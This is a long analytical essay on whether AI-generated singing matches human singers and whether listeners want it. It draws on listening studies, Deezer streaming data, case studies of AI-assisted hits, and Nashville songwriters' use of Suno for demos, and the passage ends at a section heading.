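Producers have long made this kind of selection with singers, and it isn't cheating. They record many takes and join the best parts. A singer's twentieth take requires more studio time, and her voice may be tired by then, while generating another pair of takes costs very little. But the singer can use the producer's comments on her previous nineteen takes, whereas the software starts again from the prompt unless the producer uploads an earlier result for it to build on.

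The method also depends on someone who can tell which take is worth keeping. Shulman said in the same interview that "the best music will always require human guidance", which is nearly the last line of Diplo's post. Singers have good ears for phrasing, and many could do this job well, so it is one way they might adapt. But a producer who trusts his own ears has no obvious reason to pay someone else to choose.

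### What a session singer adds

A session singer decides where to breathe and which words to stress or sing slightly late. She may change a note because the written one is awkward to sing on a particular vowel, or tell the producer that a line is hard to sing. If the producer asks her to sound less hurt in the second verse, she can change several of these things together without changing the rest of the song.

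Generators also make unrequested changes to melodies and phrasing, some of which will be improvements. But in the spring of 2026, users could not direct them precisely. Most instructions went into a style description covering the whole song. *HeartMuLa* accepted separate descriptions for the intro, verse and chorus, which is still much coarser than a comment about one word.

Suno has since narrowed the gap. In September, Shulman (2026) announced in *Introducing v6* that users could change one section of a song by describing the change in plain language, leaving the rest as it was. His example was asking for a gospel choir to sing the chorus. Users can also replace a single word of the lyrics, or isolate one part of a recording and build a beat around it. An assessment of Diplo's claim today therefore needs to account for better tools than he had in March.

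Research papers give a fair idea of what remains difficult. *Vibrato Expression Control for Singing Voice Conversion with Improving Independent Control* (2026) proposes a way to set the speed and width of a singer's vibrato separately. *YingMusic-Singer* (2025) generates a vocal from a written melody, new lyrics and a voice sample, and follows the melody closely. In *ProSing* (November 2026), Guan, Huang and colleagues applied chosen singing techniques to selected parts of a recording without changing the words, tune, timing or singer. They say that combining this kind of control with faithfulness to an existing recording remains underexplored, partly because few recordings are labelled with the techniques the singer used.

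A competent singer does all of this when a producer asks for less vibrato on the last word. The software in these papers can do some of it, but Suno's announcement of v6 doesn't mention control that fine. For now, generated vocals are more useful to a producer who will recognize a good take than to one who already knows exactly how each line should go.

Diplo still praised a human singer's voice while he was becoming more open to AI vocals. On February 8, while promoting the BTS album, he told TMZ that the group's Jungkook "doesn't need auto-tune" and has a "perfect voice", Star News Korea (2026) reported.

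### The three months before the interview

The three months in which Diplo heard AI vocals improve began around December 22 at the latest, since Wall released the episode on March 22. These are the main releases around that time:

| Release | Date | What improved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | September 2025 | More coherent song structure; voices and instruments that persist from one song to the next | Contrary Research |
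| HeartMuLa | January 2026 | Open models for songs of up to six minutes, with separate style control for each section | *HeartMuLa* |
| Suno Studio 1.2 | February 6, 2026 | Editing tools, including Warp Markers, Remove FX and Alternates | Suno |
| Suno v5.5 and Voices | March 26, 2026 | "Sharper vocals", richer arrangements, and songs in the user's own voice | Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) |

Diplo's account doesn't fit Suno's release dates well. Suno's last big improvement in singing before the interview, v5, came out about three months too early, and the next, v5.5, came out four days after the episode. The public couldn't yet use Voices at the time of the interview, though MusicRadar mentions it shortly after quoting him, which could easily lead readers to assume it was what had impressed him.

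*HeartMuLa* falls within the period, and its developers say it reaches Suno's level with academic-scale data and computing power. That made good generated singing more widely available, but a producer who could already pay for Suno had little to gain from it. Studio 1.2 gave producers more control over vocals they had already generated, but it did not include a new singing model.

Diplo may have heard v5.5 early. Suno says it holds weekly writing camps with artists and producers, but there is no evidence that he attended one or had early access. He may instead have been using Udio, since Midnight Rebels names the platform he discussed as "Udo", presumably a misspelling. If so, Suno's release dates are little help in working out what he heard.

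The simplest explanation is that Diplo came to v5 late or was counting loosely. Shulman said that people might prefer a new model to an old one by only 10% or 15% in tests, and that this figure doesn't reliably predict how much users will love the new model. A modest improvement could therefore have been enough to make generated vocals useful to Diplo for the first time, which would help explain a sudden change of mind.

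If Diplo was using the public version of Suno, the voices that convinced him came from v5, so listening tests of that model are more relevant to his claim than his "three months" suggests.

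## Listening tests of AI singing against human singing

Diplo's first claim is that generated vocals match or beat the best singers. People who agree with him often cite the figure that 97% of listeners can't tell AI music from human music. This is weaker evidence for his claim than it seems, because it doesn't measure whether the singing is better or whether people like generated songs as much. A generated song can pass as human because it is ordinary, and a listener can recognize an AI voice at once and still enjoy it. Diplo's remark to Wall was about the singing, while his argument about customers depends on what people like.

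### The 97% figure

Deezer (2025) commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries between October 6 and 10. Each person heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and tried to tell which were which. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, explains that anyone who didn't get all three right failed, so the 97% includes people who got two right.

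This is a hard test to pass. A listener who identifies each track correctly 80% of the time would still fail almost half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is only 51%. But it is not hard enough to explain the result. Someone who tosses a coin for each track passes with probability:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

Only about 270 of the 9,000 people passed, far fewer than the roughly 1,125 who would have passed by tossing coins. In a sample this large, luck would almost never move the pass rate by more than about one percentage point.

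Being unable to hear the difference can't explain this result by itself, because people who guessed evenly on each track should pass one time in eight. Something must have pushed listeners toward wrong answers. Many may have assumed that only one of the three tracks was AI, in which case they could not pass. Or one recording may have misled nearly everyone. If people guessed on the other two tracks and only 12% were right about that one, the pass rate would be 3%.

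O'Brien found some support for the second explanation when he played the same tracks to ten people. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it human. One of the ten passed, and 13 of the 30 answers (43%) were correct, a result that can't be distinguished from guessing. Deezer's announcement doesn't include scores for each track, so the cause remains unclear.

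The survey is decent evidence that most people can't reliably identify AI rock songs. It does not support the claim in BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* that "only 3% of listeners could tell the difference". Deezer promotes its own tool for detecting AI tracks, so it benefits from a result suggesting that listeners need one.

### Telling songs apart

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with songs by independent artists from a collection made in 2019, before Suno existed. Each listener heard two random pairs and two pairs closely matched in genre and sound. The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who knew none of these songs and passed an attention check, which paired Beethoven's Fifth with a song that opens with a statement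 that it isn't human.

On random pairs, listeners who picked one song as the AI one were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. On matched pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the matched songs had lyrics. The first two figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Differences in genre probably distract listeners, while similar songs let them compare the voices and production directly. A producer comparing a singer's take with a generated take of the same song has an even closer match, so he may well hear differences that a casual listener would miss.

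The 53% that Scientific American and others quote leaves out the 43% of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so all of these answers were wrong. Overall, people answered correctly only 34% of the time.

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had 1.7 to 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who had played for less than a year, depending on which other factors the researchers included. Formal music education did not help consistently.

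Listeners also wrote 317 comments explaining their choices, most often about the voice. Those who mentioned vocals, sound or technical details were right more often. One noticed "the air in the microphone" on a singer's p's and b's. Another thought a voice was AI because it never seemed to move between head voice and chest voice, the lighter and heavier ways of singing a note. Singers control these details, which suggests that their performances still made an audible difference in early 2025.

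In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026), 71 people with musical training did worse. They heard 18 short melodies and judged whether a person, an AI or both together had written each one. They correctly identified 45% of the human melodies, compared with 33% expected by chance, and were close to chance on the AI ones. But none of the melodies were sung, so the participants had no breath or vowels to judge, and the test provides little evidence about Diplo's claim.

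These tests also go out of date quickly. *Melody or Machine* describes a website where visitors hear two songs blind and choose the more realistic one. *Melody or Machine* (2025) reports the results as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated side should win more often. Recent Udio songs scored 1,093, while Udio songs from an earlier benchmark scored 887. Under the standard formula, the recent songs should win about 77% of comparisons with the earlier ones:

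1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−206/400)) ≈ 0.77

Recent songs from Udio and another generator, Riffusion, also outranked human songs. Suno's score rose too, from 902 for its older songs to 1,014 for its recent ones. Figueiredo's newest Suno songs are seven months older than v5, the version Diplo probably used, so listeners might find v5 songs harder to identify as AI. Listeners who find a song realistic may still not think it is good.

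### Liking songs without knowing their source

In some blind tests, listeners have preferred AI music. Figueiredo and colleagues cite an experiment by Grötschla and colleagues in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to similar ones by independent artists. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Zenieris in which people who didn't know the source preferred the AI music 66.7% of the time, while people who did know rated the human music 80% higher.

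These results support Diplo's argument about customers, at least those who don't know what they are hearing. They offer less support for his claim about singers, because he was comparing the software with "the best singer". Grötschla's independent artists came from the same free collection that Figueiredo used, and many of them presumably had small budgets.

Other researchers have found an advantage for human music, according to a review of 18 studies, *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026). Fans of progressive metal preferred human pieces, as did musically knowledgeable listeners judging string quartets and piano improvisations. Those studies were small, with 32 and 50 listeners, and included no generated singing. In the most relevant study in the review, Chen and Collins played Japanese pop with and without vocals to 101 people. Listeners had trouble identifying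 the AI songs but still rated the human ones as more emotionally intense. This suggests that failure to spot AI doesn't prove equal quality, although the songs differed in other ways too.

How well AI music conveys emotion also seems to depend on the emotion. In Qi, Song and Yu's *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, listeners recognized rage 78% of the time in human music and 53% of the time in music from Suno. For grief, the figures were 92% and 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This test also used instrumental pieces, so it doesn't show whether a generated voice would sing a sad ballad better than an angry rap.

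Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, asked one group of listeners to guess who had made each of 76 tracks. All were AI instrumentals from Suno v3.5 and Stable Audio. The more human people thought a track was, the more they liked it, with a correlation of 0.78 across the tracks. Sounding human may make a track more enjoyable, or people may assume that a person made the tracks they enjoy. Chang and Jing found the same link between liking and perceived human authorship among their AI melodies.

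### The voice on its own

The best evidence about singing itself comes from the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, in which research teams process the same recordings and listeners rate the resulting unaccompanied vocals. In the 2023 challenge, the best system scored about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, level with recordings of real singers.

The organizers then made the task harder. In 2025, teams had to change how a phrase was sung, for example from plain to breathy, while keeping the singer recognizable. Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, collected 480 ratings for each system:

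| What listeners judged | Best systems | Real singers |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, out of 5 | About 3.7 | About 3.9 |
| Singing style | About 70% | About 90% |
| Identity of the singer | Five systems with no significant difference from real recordings | About 70% |

Real singers don't get perfect scores either, so the gap in naturalness is smaller than a score of 3.7 might suggest. The gap is probably not due to chance, because 480 ratings give a margin of error of about 0.1 if individual ratings typically vary by about one point. The gap in style is bigger. Systems did worst with breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato, all of which change from moment to moment. They did better with falsetto and other styles that mostly alter the overall quality of the voice.

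This suggests that software can copy a singer's vocal identity more easily than their singing style, which fits the lack of fine control over generated vocals. But the challenge is not a test of Suno, because the systems in it start from a human performance. The test recordings also came from only one tenor and one alto, so the gap could have been larger or smaller with other singers.

Researchers have run similar tests on spoken voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 50 listeners distinguished human speech from generic AI speech with an average sensitivity, or d′, of 1.30. A d′ of zero means guessing, and 1.30 corresponds to about 74% correct for a listener with no bias toward either answer. That is close to the 75% for Figueiredo's matched songs with lyrics, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Singers stretch vowels and use a much wider pitch range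 than speakers do, which gives software more chances to make mistakes, but a loud backing track can hide small ones.

### Typical takes and the best take

Researchers normally test typical output. For *VocalRender* (2026), a system that sings from a written score, more than 20 listeners compared pairs of samples for naturalness. The researchers drew the samples at random from 1,736 segments. Twenty volunteers and ten experts from conservatories and professional troupes rated *Tutti* (2026), which generates several singers at once, on a five-point scale.

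Random samples make a comparison between two programs fair, since a research team could otherwise gain an advantage by spending longer choosing its samples, but they are the wrong way to test Diplo's claim, which was about his best takes.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters when the singer gets several takes too. Suppose that generated takes average 3.7 and a singer's takes average 3.9, as in the challenge, and that both vary from take to take with a standard deviation of 0.3. The spread is an assumption, but it is enough to illustrate the point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 takes is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above:

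- Best of 20 generated takes: 3.7 + 1.87 × 0.3 = 4.26
- Best of five sung takes: 3.9 + 1.16 × 0.3 = 4.25

The producer ends up with equally good vocals, even though the software is worse on average. If he hires a better singer, whose takes average 4.2, her best of five would score about 4.55, and he would need more than 200 generated takes to match it. Software can therefore catch up with a competent session singer through quantity long before it catches up with an exceptional one, and Diplo's claim was about exceptional singers.

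Figueiredo's test includes some of this selection, because people usually post songs they are pleased with. But nobody knows how many versions each user threw away, and the human songs were not by top singers. A proper test would give the same song and the same amount of time to excellent singers and to a producer using a song generator, then put the best take from each over the same backing track. It would be better to use whole songs than clips, since a voice can impress for 20 seconds and become tiresome by the second chorus. Diplo could run much of this test in his own studio if somebody else hid which take was which.

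### What happens when people know

Listeners may also judge a recording differently once they know AI made it. Researchers can measure this by playing everyone the same music and changing only what they say about it. A review by He and Sun covers experiments by Shank, Ansani, Dunham and Chia, each with colleagues, and one by Wu and Holmes (2026). *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports a larger experiment with sung music.

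| Experiment | Listeners | Music | Effect of saying it was AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shank and colleagues | 136 to 399 in each of five experiments | Classical and electronic | Lower liking for classical, little or none for some electronic music |
| Ansani and colleagues | 120 | Classical piano | Lower liking, quality and engagement |
| Dunham and colleagues | 50 and 372 | The same music under both descriptions | Lower appreciation and emotional intensity |
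| Chia and colleagues | 64 | Eight AI pop songs | No general penalty, and more positive emotion |
| Wu and Holmes | 300 | Instrumental | Fewer imagined stories and less engagement with them |
| Stammer and colleagues | 178 | AI instrumentals | 2.88 out of 5 for liking, against 3.18 when described as film soundtracks |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 400 | Songs with Norwegian lyrics | No difference found |

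The penalty is clearest for classical music, where people expect a composer or pianist to express something. It looks weaker in pop and electronic music, the genres Diplo works in. The two experiments closest to his work, Chia's and Fleckenstein's, found no general penalty.

Both studies have limits. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* notes that Chia's listeners were a small group of university students in Singapore. Fleckenstein's were native English speakers listening to Norwegian, so most of them presumably couldn't understand the words. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the human and AI groups, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

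Fleckenstein's listeners did pay attention to what they read, since they rated songs lower on every measure after reading that the musician had behaved immorally. They reacted in much the same way when the supposed musician was an AI model. This partly supports Nick Cave's view that the life behind a song matters, because a few sentences about the musician changed how people felt about the song. But whether the supposed musician was human or AI made no detectable difference by itself.

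Stammer and colleagues' result is also uncertain. After they accounted for listeners' attitudes to AI and other traits, the advantage of the soundtrack description fell from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.43, so the data are consistent with both no effect and the full original difference. Calling a track a soundtrack may also lead people to expect professional work, not just work made by a human.

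Listeners seem to react more strongly when money is involved. In a working paper summarized in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement found that people were willing to pay less for AI music once they knew its source. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. This is a problem for Diplo's claim that customers want only the best product made quickest and cheapest, at least when they know the music is AI-made. If the same recording is worth less to them after they learn that AI made it, its origin is part of what they are buying.

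In Deezer's survey, 80% of respondents said services should clearly label fully AI-generated music. Among people who use streaming services, 45% wanted to filter it out and 40% said they would skip it without listening, although 66% would play it at least once out of curiosity. Only 11% of all respondents thought AI songs should be treated the same as human ones in the charts.

The 40% who say they would skip an AI song seem to contradict Diplo's 99%, but he expects people to say one thing and do another. Edelblum and Poe's experiments, which He and Sun's review also covers, partly support his view. People who said they were reluctant to listen to AI music became less resistant after hearing some, but remained somewhat reluctant to endorse or support it. Many of the 40% would probably let an AI song play if they already liked it.

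## What streaming data and hit songs show about demand

Diplo's second claim is that about 99% of people want the best product made quickest and cheapest. Streaming services record what people play, so their data can show whether listeners accept AI music, but not whether they would choose it for being cheap. Whether a track took five minutes or five months to make, subscribers pay the same monthly fee and wait the same time to hear it. The savings from a generated vocal go to the producer or the record company.

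### Half the uploads and a few percent of the plays

Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on AI uploads. In late April 2026, AI tracks made up 44% of its daily uploads, or about 75,000 songs, according to Fast Company Middle East's *This AI-generated song got a very human makeover*. By October, people were uploading nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and these made up more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The two reports are consistent. If 75,000 songs were 44% of uploads in April, people were also uploading about 95,000 other tracks a day. If that number stayed the same, 90,000 AI tracks would be about 49% of an average day's total in October, so a share above half on peak days is plausible.

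The same tracks get only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. If 85% still holds, the share of all plays that come from real people listening to AI tracks is:

- Low end: 1% × 0.15 = 0.15%
- High end: 3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

That is between one play in 670 and one in 220. "Up to" suggests that the fraud rate was sometimes lower, so the real share could be higher, but it could exceed 3% only if Deezer is failing to detect many AI tracks.

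The upload figure covers one day's new tracks, while the plays are spread over everything released in the past century, so the two figures don't show that half of all music gets 1% of the attention. Suno has told investors that its users make 7 million songs a day, matching Spotify's whole catalog every two weeks, which implies a catalog of about 98 million songs. One day's 90,000 AI tracks would be about 0.09% of that catalog, so they would get about 0.09% of plays if people chose songs at random.

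A fairer comparison uses all the accumulated AI tracks. Deezer detected more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. If the rest of its catalog is about as big as Spotify's, AI tracks would be roughly 30% of the total, still far more than their share of plays. But the 42 million is hard to reconcile with the daily figures. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that Deezer identified 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, which leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day. Deezer may also have been scanning older tracks.

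Most human musicians also get very few plays, because most plays go to famous songs. To measure what listeners think of AI music, Deezer would have to compare AI tracks with tracks that unknown human artists uploaded in the same month. Its announcements don't include that comparison.

Deezer's own policy also reduces plays of AI tracks. It excludes them from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so subscribers have to find them some other way. A service that recommended them freely would probably record a higher share of plays.

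### The AI songs already in people's playlists

The playlists of new Deezer subscribers give some evidence of what happens on other services. Deezer reported in November that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In its new survey with Ipsos, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. If the new subscribers resemble the people surveyed, at least 31% of users have an AI track and don't know it, because the two groups add up to 131% and must overlap.

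This supports Diplo's view that people will accept AI music in practice whatever they say about it. But one track is a low bar. Suppose everyone has 1,000 tracks in their playlists and AI tracks are scattered among them at random. For 57% of people to have at least one, the share p of AI tracks has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.57

This gives p ≈ 0.08%, or fewer than one track in a thousand. In reality, some people probably collect AI songs while others have none, so the average could be much higher. Still, the 57% figure is compatible with AI music being a tiny part of what most people keep.

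Since the 2025 survey, the share of streaming users who would play a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity has fallen from 66% to 61%, but the share who want to filter such songs out has also fallen, from 45% to 41%. Only 37% of Americans now call AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 percentage points from a year earlier.

### How Deezer finds AI tracks, and what it may miss

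Deezer's software checks the audio for signatures that song generators leave in a recording, instead of relying on what the uploader says. Deezer's researchers have described one signature that comes from the decoder, which can leave faint, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum as it turns tokens back into sound. A program can detect these peaks even though listeners don't notice them.

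Wendel says the tool can detect music from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and that Deezer can extend it to others if it has examples to learn from. The company has also made progress on detecting music from generators for which it has no examples. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that Deezer claims to filter 99.9% of AI-generated music.

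A 0.1% miss rate would let through only about 90 tracks a day, but Deezer can calculate such a rate only from tracks whose origin it already knows. It may miss tracks made with an unfamiliar generator, or processed heavily enough to hide the signature, without ever finding out.

The bigger limitation of Deezer's figures for judging Diplo's claim is that they cover only *fully* AI-generated music. They may not count a track in which a producer lays a generated vocal over his own beat, which is roughly the way of working Diplo described. The 1–3% could therefore include almost none of the records that experienced producers make with generated vocals, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. Three popular songs give a better idea of how listeners respond to such vocals.

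### "RUBBERZ"

Fenix Flexin, a rapper from the Los Angeles group Shoreline Mafia, released "RUBBERZ" on June 5, 2026. It is a 1980s-style synth-pop song, sung in a British accent that reminded critics of Morrissey. Snippets he posted before the release led listeners to suspect that the song was made with AI. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him about it on June 2, he said he could understand why people thought so and attributed the sound to the music his father used to play. He later denied it outright in an Instagram comment.

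On July 30 the producer Medasin published an argument that Flexin had generated the whole song with Treblo, a free service formerly called Sonauto. He showed that Treblo could easily reproduce the vocal style, and that one of Flexin's snippets had "Sonauto" in its filename. Treblo then released a tool for recognizing music made with its service, which rated the song "Very likely Treblo", according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026). The company puts the tool's rate of false alarms below one in 10,000. One of its founders said that someone appeared to have used its model to find a sound that millions of people connected with.

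When Flexin admitted in early August that he had used AI, he told a fan to "keep up with the times or get left behind", which is very close to Diplo's advice. Medasin thinks Flexin recorded layers of his own voice over the Treblo vocal to make it look real, according to *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026).

The song reached No. 58 on the *Billboard* Hot 100, the main American singles chart, and *Stereogum* called it the first AI-generated hit to do so. By August it had more than 35 million plays on Spotify, according to a Chinese business article, 凤凰网's *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026). Treblo's team has four people and the software was free, which makes the song a strong example of a popular product made quickly and cheaply.

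It is less clear what listeners knew. Euronews' *'Rubberz'* (2026) takes the song as proof that fans and artists can definitely tell when music is AI-generated. Some could, but the people who post suspicions online are a small and attentive part of an audience that size, and many others may have heard nothing about the argument. The song stayed popular even as the evidence against it built up. Comparing daily plays before and after Flexin's admission would show much more than the total does.

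Flexin was also well known already, and several other rappers publicly praised the song. The same recording from an anonymous uploader might have found few listeners. This fits Diplo's idea that a distinct brand now matters more than a human voice.

### "Through My Soul"

A songwriter named Thong Viet used AI to make "Through My Soul", which is credited to Enlly Blue, a singer who doesn't exist. In October 2025, Enlly Blue entered *Billboard*'s Emerging Artists chart at No. 44 and the song reached No. 15 in Rock Digital Song Sales, according to VICE's *At Least One AI Generated Artist Has Appeared on the Billboard Charts*.

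The song's sales chart position is less impressive than it sounds. Reaching it took only 1,000 downloads, according to GOOD's *If a song moves you does it matter who made it*. Few people still buy downloads, so a small group of fans can put almost any song on a sales chart. Later figures are better evidence of demand. The song has more than 11 million views on YouTube, and in September 2026 the project had about 385,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, according to RouteNote (2026).

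Listeners could have found out about the AI, but only if they looked. Enlly's Spotify biography mentions "touches of creative AI" alongside soulful vocals and personal storytelling, but it doesn't make clear that the singer isn't real. Albums under the name also credit people as writers and arrangers. It is therefore hard to tell how many of those listeners chose an AI singer and how many thought they were hearing a woman.

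People eventually sang the song, though Viet didn't hire them. The record label Jazz Is Dead and an advertising agency wanted to promote a stamp for music played by humans, so they asked Adrian Younge and Ali Shaheed Muhammad, who were reluctant, to cover the AI hit. In *Played By Humans* (Moraes), the label explains that the original had more than 25 million streams and that the difference was supposed to be undeniable once people played it. The singer Loren Oden laughed at how many words the song crammed into each line. He recorded it without pitch correction, with a full orchestra and a band in one room.

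The human version came out in April 2026 and has had significantly fewer plays than the original, Fast Company Middle East reported in June. This is weak evidence for Diplo's view, because the original came out about six months earlier and already had an audience. Covers of hits also usually do worse than the hits, whoever sings them. By then, the label had stopped treating it as a contest and told readers that it didn't care if they preferred the AI version.

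Younge found the original soulless, but after performing the song live he thought it was beautiful and planned to play it on tour. He may have disliked the original performance of a good song. If so, the original's plays are partly evidence of demand for the song rather than for its generated vocal.

### "I Run"

The British dance act HAVEN had a hit on TikTok with "I Run" in the autumn of 2025. Many listeners thought the uncredited singer was the British R&B star Jorja Smith. One of the producers, Harrison Walker, said he had sung the part himself and used AI to transform his voice. Streaming services removed the track after record-industry bodies complained that it impersonated another artist. HAVEN then re-released it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and the new version became a chart hit in Britain.

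Neither version's success shows exactly what listeners wanted. Some people presumably played the first because they thought Smith was singing, which is demand for a particular human singer. The second did well after months of free publicity from the first. But the song still succeeded with a human singer, so its success didn't depend on software doing something a singer couldn't. Aragon replaced the original vocal because rights holders objected to it, not because listeners did.

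A person chose or shaped the material in all three songs, and none was openly presented as AI from the start. The songs show that millions of people will play a generated vocal they like, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would knowingly choose one. Hits are also a biased sample, because the press doesn't cover the tens of thousands of AI tracks that were uploaded on the same day and never played.

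### People who pay to make songs

The strongest evidence that people will pay for AI music comes from Suno, but it mostly shows demand for making songs. Suno's chief executive put its annual revenue rate at $300 million in February 2026. With two million paying subscribers, that is about $12.50 each a month, roughly the price of a music streaming subscription.

Suno also says that 90% of its daily users make something. A high share is unsurprising, because people open a song generator to generate songs, but it does suggest that few go there simply to listen.

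A comparison with Deezer shows the same thing. The AI tracks that Deezer receives each day, from all generators, are a tiny fraction of the daily output that Suno reported to investors in the fall of 2025:

90,000 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 1.3%

Even if all those tracks came from Suno, about 99% of its songs would never reach Deezer. Many are rejected takes, and others are birthday presents, jokes or private experiments that users play a few times.

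These users want music made quickly and cheaply, as Diplo says, but they are also paying to take part in making it, and part of the appeal is that the song is theirs. Suno's business depends on a quick version of the enjoyment Fantano defended. A subscriber who makes a song for a friend's wedding probably wasn't going to hire a session singer, so Suno's revenue doesn't measure how much work singers have lost.

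### How the services have responded

Streaming services have spent 2026 adding labels and filters for AI music, partly to stop streaming fraud and partly because users ask for them. Services would have little reason to tell listeners where music comes from if nearly all of them were indifferent.

| Organization | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Gives artists a "Verified by Spotify" badge, since April 30 | Listener activity and outside information such as tour dates |
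| Apple Music | Has used AI Transparency Tags since March | Information from record labels |
| Deezer | Labels AI tracks, keeps them out of recommendations and pays nothing for fraudulent plays | Analysis of the sound |
| Played by Humans | Offers musicians a stamp for recordings played by people | Analysis of the sound |

Spotify's badge verifies the artist, not the recording. Fenix Flexin might well qualify despite "RUBBERZ" because he has a real career and fans, while a talented beginner who has never toured might not. Apple's tags depend on honest disclosure, and Flexin spent about two months denying that he had used AI. Analyzing the sound avoids both problems but requires a rule for mixed recordings. The Played by Humans tool checks for music that is at least 85% human-made, and a generated vocal on an otherwise human record could complicate that calculation.

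Deezer became stricter in July, when it said it would delete AI tracks that were linked to fake plays or that nobody had played for six months. In August, Suno took its own steps against mass production of songs. Those steps may do little harm to its business, since most subscribers seem to be making songs for themselves rather than flooding streaming services.

Charts have also begun to exclude AI music. Tate (2026) reports in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* that the major record companies called for a ban in July. Australia's recording industry association, ARIA, then decided to remove AI tracks from its charts, although Barnett (2026) points out in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that streaming services still carry and profit from them. The record companies compete with AI music for chart places, so their position is weak evidence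 of what listeners want. But in Deezer's 2026 survey, 60% of streaming users also wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts.

Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticizes the new rules for covering AI recordings but not AI-assisted writing. Under these rules, Oden's "Through My Soul" would count as human, although the song came from a computer. A producer with a promising AI track would have a reason to hire a singer before releasing it, even if he preferred the generated vocal.

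Deezer may soon have better evidence on what listeners want. It has promised that, before the end of 2026, users will be able to filter AI tracks, albums and artists out of their search results. If 41% of users turn the filter on, Diplo's 99% will be very hard to defend. Low use would be harder to interpret, because many people never change their settings. Deezer could address this by turning the filter on for a random group of users, telling them, and counting how many turn it off.

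## What has happened to paid work for singers and musicians

Diplo's fourth claim is that creative people must adapt or leave. Reports from songwriters, studios and session players don't show musicians who use AI keeping their incomes while those who refuse lose theirs, as we would expect if he were right. The clearest winners so far are people who used to hire other musicians, and many of those losing work could master the software and still not get their fees back.

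### Nashville's demos

In Nashville, a publisher who likes a songwriter's demo may pass it to a label, a manager and eventually a star. The fullest account of how AI has changed this trade is a December 2025 report for The Verge, which Digitpatrox reposted as *The future of country music is here, and it's AI*. At the start of 2024, few professionals in the city had tried a song generator. By the end of 2025, according to the songwriter Trannie Anderson, everyone was using them, "from entry-level songwriters to the top dogs".

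The songwriter Patrick Irwin was equally impressed and disturbed when one of his co-writers made demos with the AI music generator Suno. The co-writer uploaded a voice memo of a guitar and a voice, then typed a short description that included "traditional country" and "male vocal". Thirty seconds later they had two full demos with drums, bass, electric guitars and backing harmonies, and they didn't have to pay any musicians.

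Most writers still come up with the words and melody themselves, because they find Suno's lyrics full of clichés. They use Suno to make the recording, for its speed as well as its price. Maggie Reaves, a songwriter with a publishing deal, had one day to write something for a major artist. She wrote the song and "threw it in Suno", and her publisher said it was going straight to the star. Another star texted Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, to ask for songs, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by Rolling Stone, *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*. Christy sent back an AI demo almost at once, and the star wanted to record it.

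Software can take a demo singer's job well before its vocals match the best singers and make Diplo's first claim true, because a demo only has to help a star imagine singing the song. The Verge found the voice to be the weakest part of Suno's demos, grainy and overly pitch-corrected. Reaves said about 70% of the output was good enough to play in a car, where traffic noise covers the flaws.

Some writers go further and use voice conversion to put the star's own voice on the demo. The manager of country singer Dustin Lynch confirmed that Lynch receives such pitches. WNXP, a Nashville radio station, kept hearing about songwriters who alter demo voices to improve their chances, though none would discuss it on the record. Voice conversion removes another reason to hire a singer, because a man pitching a song to a woman can now sing the demo himself and convert his voice.

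### What a writer saves on 50 demos

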